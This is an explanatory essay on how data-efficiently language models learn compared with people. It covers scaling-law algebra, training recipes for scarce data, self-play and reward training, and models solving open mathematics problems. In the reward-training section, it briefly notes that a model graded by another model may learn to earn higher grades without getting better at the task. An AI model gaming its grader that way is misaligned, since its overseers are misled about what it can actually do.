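Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. People also reliably learn recent subjects such as mathematics and programming, so he thinks they have a better way of learning. If he is right, more data of the same kind would widen what models can do without fixing their poor generalisation.

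### How much data a bigger model could save

Bigger models need less data to reach the same standard, so one reply to Patel is that models will learn more efficiently as they grow. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He answers with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

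L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is the earlier formula for a model's average penalty L after training on D tokens, with one new term, A/N^α, which is the penalty for having only N parameters. Researchers estimate the constants from many training runs.

One pass through the data takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed computing budget a developer can have more parameters only by using less data. Raising N by 1 per cent reduces the parameter penalty by about α per cent of its size. The matching cut in D raises the data penalty by about β per cent of its size. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

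α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If N grows without limit, the parameter penalty disappears. The data penalty can then be 1 + β/α times as large for the same total, which means that the data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Hoffmann's constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, re-estimated the constants in 2024 after finding problems with the original fit, and its estimates give about 7. Patel rounds the figure to 10. With the original constants, unlimited parameters would cut the training data needed from 30 trillion tokens to about 3.5 trillion. That is still more than 12,000 times as many words as a person takes in by age 18, on Patel's estimate.

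The algebra is correct, but it applies only to a model that starts with the best balance of parameters and data. Kim and colleagues put that balance at about 20 tokens per parameter, and note that developers sometimes use 2,000 because smaller models are cheaper to run. At that ratio, the same formula gives a saving of about 200-fold. This exception may not help the largest models much, since a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would be in balance.

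The calculation also assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than those used to fit it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it already fits badly when data are scarce. Because the formula adds the two penalties, it predicts that extra data will help a small model and a large one equally. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, and found that extra data helped the larger ones more. They proposed a formula in which the two penalties interact. When they fitted both formulas to the results for the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the results for the largest, the new formula's typical error was about a fifth of the old one's. This is a reason not to rely on Patel's factor for an infinitely large model, though it doesn't show whether the factor is too high or too low.

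His most important assumption is that the training method stays the same. The Chinchilla law describes models that read each text once, trained to make the best use of limited computing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) contrasts this with the opposite case, in which the text is fixed and computing is unlimited. The best method for one case may not be best for the other, because a developer who can always get more text has little reason to make a model learn more from each page.

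The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests that the brain is enormous for the amount of data it receives, and that engineers should try training vast networks on little data with quite different settings. This is still speculation, because published experiments on scarce data use networks thousands of times smaller than a brain.

### Getting more from the same text

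The simplest way to get more out of a limited body of text is to train on it several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes help almost as much as the same amount of new text. After that, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), repeated text and surplus parameters both bring sharply diminishing returns. Eventually the model overfits, which means it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

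Kim and colleagues studied this with only 200 million tokens, which by Patel's estimate is about as many words as someone hears and reads by age 13. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So unless the training method changes, adding parameters can stop helping, which the Chinchilla law does not allow for.

They then strengthened the weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that the model keeps only patterns with enough support in the data. With weight decay at up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models kept improving. Averaging several separately trained models, called an ensemble, helped further because each model learns somewhat different features of the text and some of their errors cancel out.

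Xu and colleagues added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a memorised passage. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took their idea from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which combines the predictions of every program that fits the data. They saved many versions of a network during training and taught each new version partly to imitate the one before. They then combined the versions, giving more weight to those that helped most on text held back from training.

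| Source | Change of method | Tokens of text | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Stronger weight decay, one model | 200 million | 2.1 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Ensemble of five models | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.2 times |
| Xu and colleagues | Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 200–400 million | 1.3 times |
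| Mandal and colleagues | Many saved versions, 960 passes in total | 100 million | 12.9 times |

The savings are not directly comparable because each team started from a different baseline. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a standard method that already used the best number of passes and parameters. Mandal and colleagues compared theirs with a reference recipe called nanochat, and relative to that baseline, a plain ensemble of eight models already gave about a tenfold saving.

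More recent work suggests that the limit is still moving. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an earlier recipe for training on scarce data gave worse results beyond a certain amount of computing. That recipe kept settings such as weight decay the same for every model size. When Baron and colleagues adjusted these settings to the size of the model and the number of passes through the data, and added ensembles, more computing kept helping over the range they studied. With 100 million tokens, they reduced perplexity by 14 per cent compared with the earlier recipe at its best.

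Some data savings are larger when a model has already been trained on a lot of text. Kim and colleagues took a model that Meta had pre-trained and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a model trained on 73 billion. But better settings accounted for about half of the improvement on the smaller set, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier study. Tuning them might have raised its score too.

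These experiments show that present networks could learn much more from a given text than they do. But even with a 13-fold saving, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would still need about 8,000 times as many words as a person. Kim and colleagues also found that the penalty falls at nearly the same rate with extra data under all three of their recipes. If that continues, better recipes will reduce the data needed by a constant factor, and Patel may be right that people are on a different curve. But Kim and colleagues compared the recipes on at most 1.6 billion tokens, far too few to establish what happens with trillions.

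Mandal and colleagues' results also suggest how much a network can learn from about 75 million words, well within what a person hears while growing up. Their best ensemble answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on one science test and 49 per cent on another, where guessing would score about 25 per cent on each. These scores show that the ensemble learned from its training, but it is still far from general intelligence.

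*AI Learning Efficiency*, a post on a Wellesley College website, goes further than Patel and calls the technique behind language models "fundamentally incompatible" with learning language from only millions of tokens. The BabyLM contests are evidence against this for grammar, since several entries learned most of the grammar tested from 10 or 100 million words. The post adds that any system that succeeds will have departed from the standard design of language models. This claim is hard to refute unless its author says in advance whether a change such as stronger weight decay counts as a departure.

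### How much text there is

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They left out low-quality text and allowed for several training passes through the rest. They expected training sets to reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032. Baron and colleagues cite only 2026, which makes the forecast sound more definite than it was.

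The stock of web text also grows slowly, by about 3 per cent a year in the estimates Kim and colleagues use, while the computing used for pre-training quadruples each year. At those rates, text takes more than 20 years to double and computing takes six months. A developer now training on 30 trillion tokens could still find perhaps ten times as many, but by the Chinchilla law that would only roughly halve the penalty due to limited data.

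The total number of tokens may not be the most important limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes between the quantity of data, their quality, and their coverage of different skills. For example, the web contains many finished financial models but few recordings of how an analyst built one. More ordinary web pages would do little to fill that gap, but it could be filled by recording analysts at work, which doesn't depend on how fast the web grows.

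This is why developers pay so many experts. The practical claim could therefore be true of only some skills. People can demonstrate bookkeeping cheaply and often, but nobody can collect thousands of examples of handling a type of crisis that has happened twice.

### Making new data by computation

A learner can also create its own data. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program DeepMind described in full in 2018. It learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone, without studying any human games.

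1. A neural network looked at a position, gave each legal move a probability p, and estimated the result of the game as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. A search program used these numbers to explore promising lines of play, and produced an improved set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chose moves this way for both sides until the game ended with a result z.
4. Training then adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, apart from a small term for weight decay.

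The first part of the formula brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results. The second trains it to immediately choose moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search then uses the improved network and finds even better moves.

After training on 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It needed no human data, but it did not learn efficiently from each game. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000, about one three-hundredth of the number AlphaZero trained on.

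AlphaZero's games added almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense, because a fairly short program, given some random numbers, could generate them all. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best. But nobody can work out the best moves from the rules in a feasible time, so a learner gains a lot from computing some of the rules' consequences. A learner can therefore generate a practically endless supply of useful exercises from a fixed set of facts.

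Developers use a similar idea to train language models by reward, which Patel describes as a way of turning computing into data. In one common method, a model writes several answers to a question and a program marks them. Each answer's score is its mark minus the average mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. If 4 out of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

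So the model must already have some chance of success. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Patel says this is why developers still need experts, whose worked examples make success likely enough for practice to begin. A model that has learned to solve easier problems may then have a chance at harder ones, so people don't need to provide new examples for every step.

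The method also depends on checkable answers. A computer can compare a number with the correct one, run a program's tests or verify each step of a formal proof. It can't check a historian's explanation or a therapist's advice in the same way. For such tasks, developers can use marking guides from experts or have another model grade the answers, but the model being trained may then learn to get higher grades without getting better at the task.

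Forethought argues that this kind of training can take models beyond the best human examples, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, even if nobody could find them from the product alone. But Forethought expects improvement to get harder above human level, where there are no better demonstrations to collect. It also says that what models learn from rewards still seems to carry over only fairly weakly to other tasks. Unlimited practice at mathematics may therefore do little to improve skills that nobody can mark automatically.

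Self-generated data can help even without a checker. Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of this text and the original. The new model's average penalty was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the first. The generated text added no new information about the world, so the extra training must have helped the new model learn more from the original text. Other researchers have found that models can get worse when they train mainly on text from earlier models. Kim and colleagues say they avoided this by mixing in real text.

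Computation cannot supply a fact that the data do not determine. A model can practise algebra indefinitely without learning whether a new drug is safe, because someone has to run an experiment to find that out.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Language models have helped find answers that nobody had found before, which they could not do if they only returned what their training text contains. An early example was Google DeepMind's FunSearch. In 2023 its developers used a language model to write short programs, scored each program automatically, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. One problem was to choose as many points as possible, with no three in a line, from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, or 6,561 points in total. The best answer known before then had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

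The answer was new, but the language model did not find it alone. People chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the model's suggestions, and the system could discard any number of bad ones. The result is therefore better evidence about what a model can do with a scoring program than about what it understands.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is a more direct test. It contains 68 open problems of the kind posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a fixed-budget run.

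Claims that an AI system has solved an open problem need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website about these problems, explained that he had listed them as open because he knew of no solutions, and that the model had found published ones. This was a useful literature search, but it was evidence of good retrieval rather than new mathematics.

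If Astra's two solutions are new, they contradict Roitblat's view that a model can reproduce an insight only because people have already published it. A sceptic can still say that the model combined known techniques, though most human proofs probably do that too. A sceptic can also say that two successes in 68 is a poor result for a system trained on far more mathematics than any person has read. This objection is harder to assess, because people had failed to solve any of the 68, and nobody knows how many a mathematician would solve on the same budget.

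The result shows more about Astra's range than about how quickly it learns. Astra needed an enormous amount of mathematical text before it could solve either problem, and its success doesn't show that it could master a new branch of mathematics from one textbook, as a good student can.

### Whether slow learning matters

Patel himself gives the best reason to think that inefficient learning may not matter much for many jobs. If a person had to read every public program on the website GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training. The trainee would be near retirement before starting work and could then do only one job at a time. A developer can train a model on all of that text at once and use it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful learning can pay for itself.

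This works best for common tasks. Suppose a model can handle 95 per cent of the tasks in a job, and a worker does 40 tasks a week. The worker would still have to do about two a week that the model cannot. If the same kinds of unusual task keep coming up, developers can add them to the next model's training, but if they are different every week, the job still needs someone who learns quickly. Patel thinks software engineering is partly this second kind of job, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

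A broadly trained model can also learn some new tasks quickly, as Astra did with the games in ARC-AGI-3. If a user wants help with an unfamiliar task today, the trillions of words the model read beforehand make no difference to them. This reliance on earlier training matters more when a task takes months to learn, because a model with fixed parameters can keep what it learns only in notes or in its prompt. If the model's training hasn't prepared it for the task, its developers still have to collect examples.

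Forethought accepts that current models learn inefficiently but expects AI systems to help solve the problem. It argues that once these systems can do AI research as well as people, they could design a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. A method developed inside a data centre might likewise work on tasks outside it. The example offers only limited support, because chess and Go have exact rules and a clear result, unlike most work.

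Inefficient learning could also slow AI research. Current models understand the transformer design partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A new design would have none of these, and a model that needs many examples to learn might understand it poorly, even if another copy of that model had invented it. Forethought thinks AI systems could write the missing examples themselves, though this would take some time and computing.

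It also acknowledges that a shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but much less material showing how a good researcher decides which experiment to try next. The human brain is evidence that a far more efficient way of learning is physically possible, but developers who rely on AI systems to discover it must first use today's inefficient methods to teach those systems to do research.
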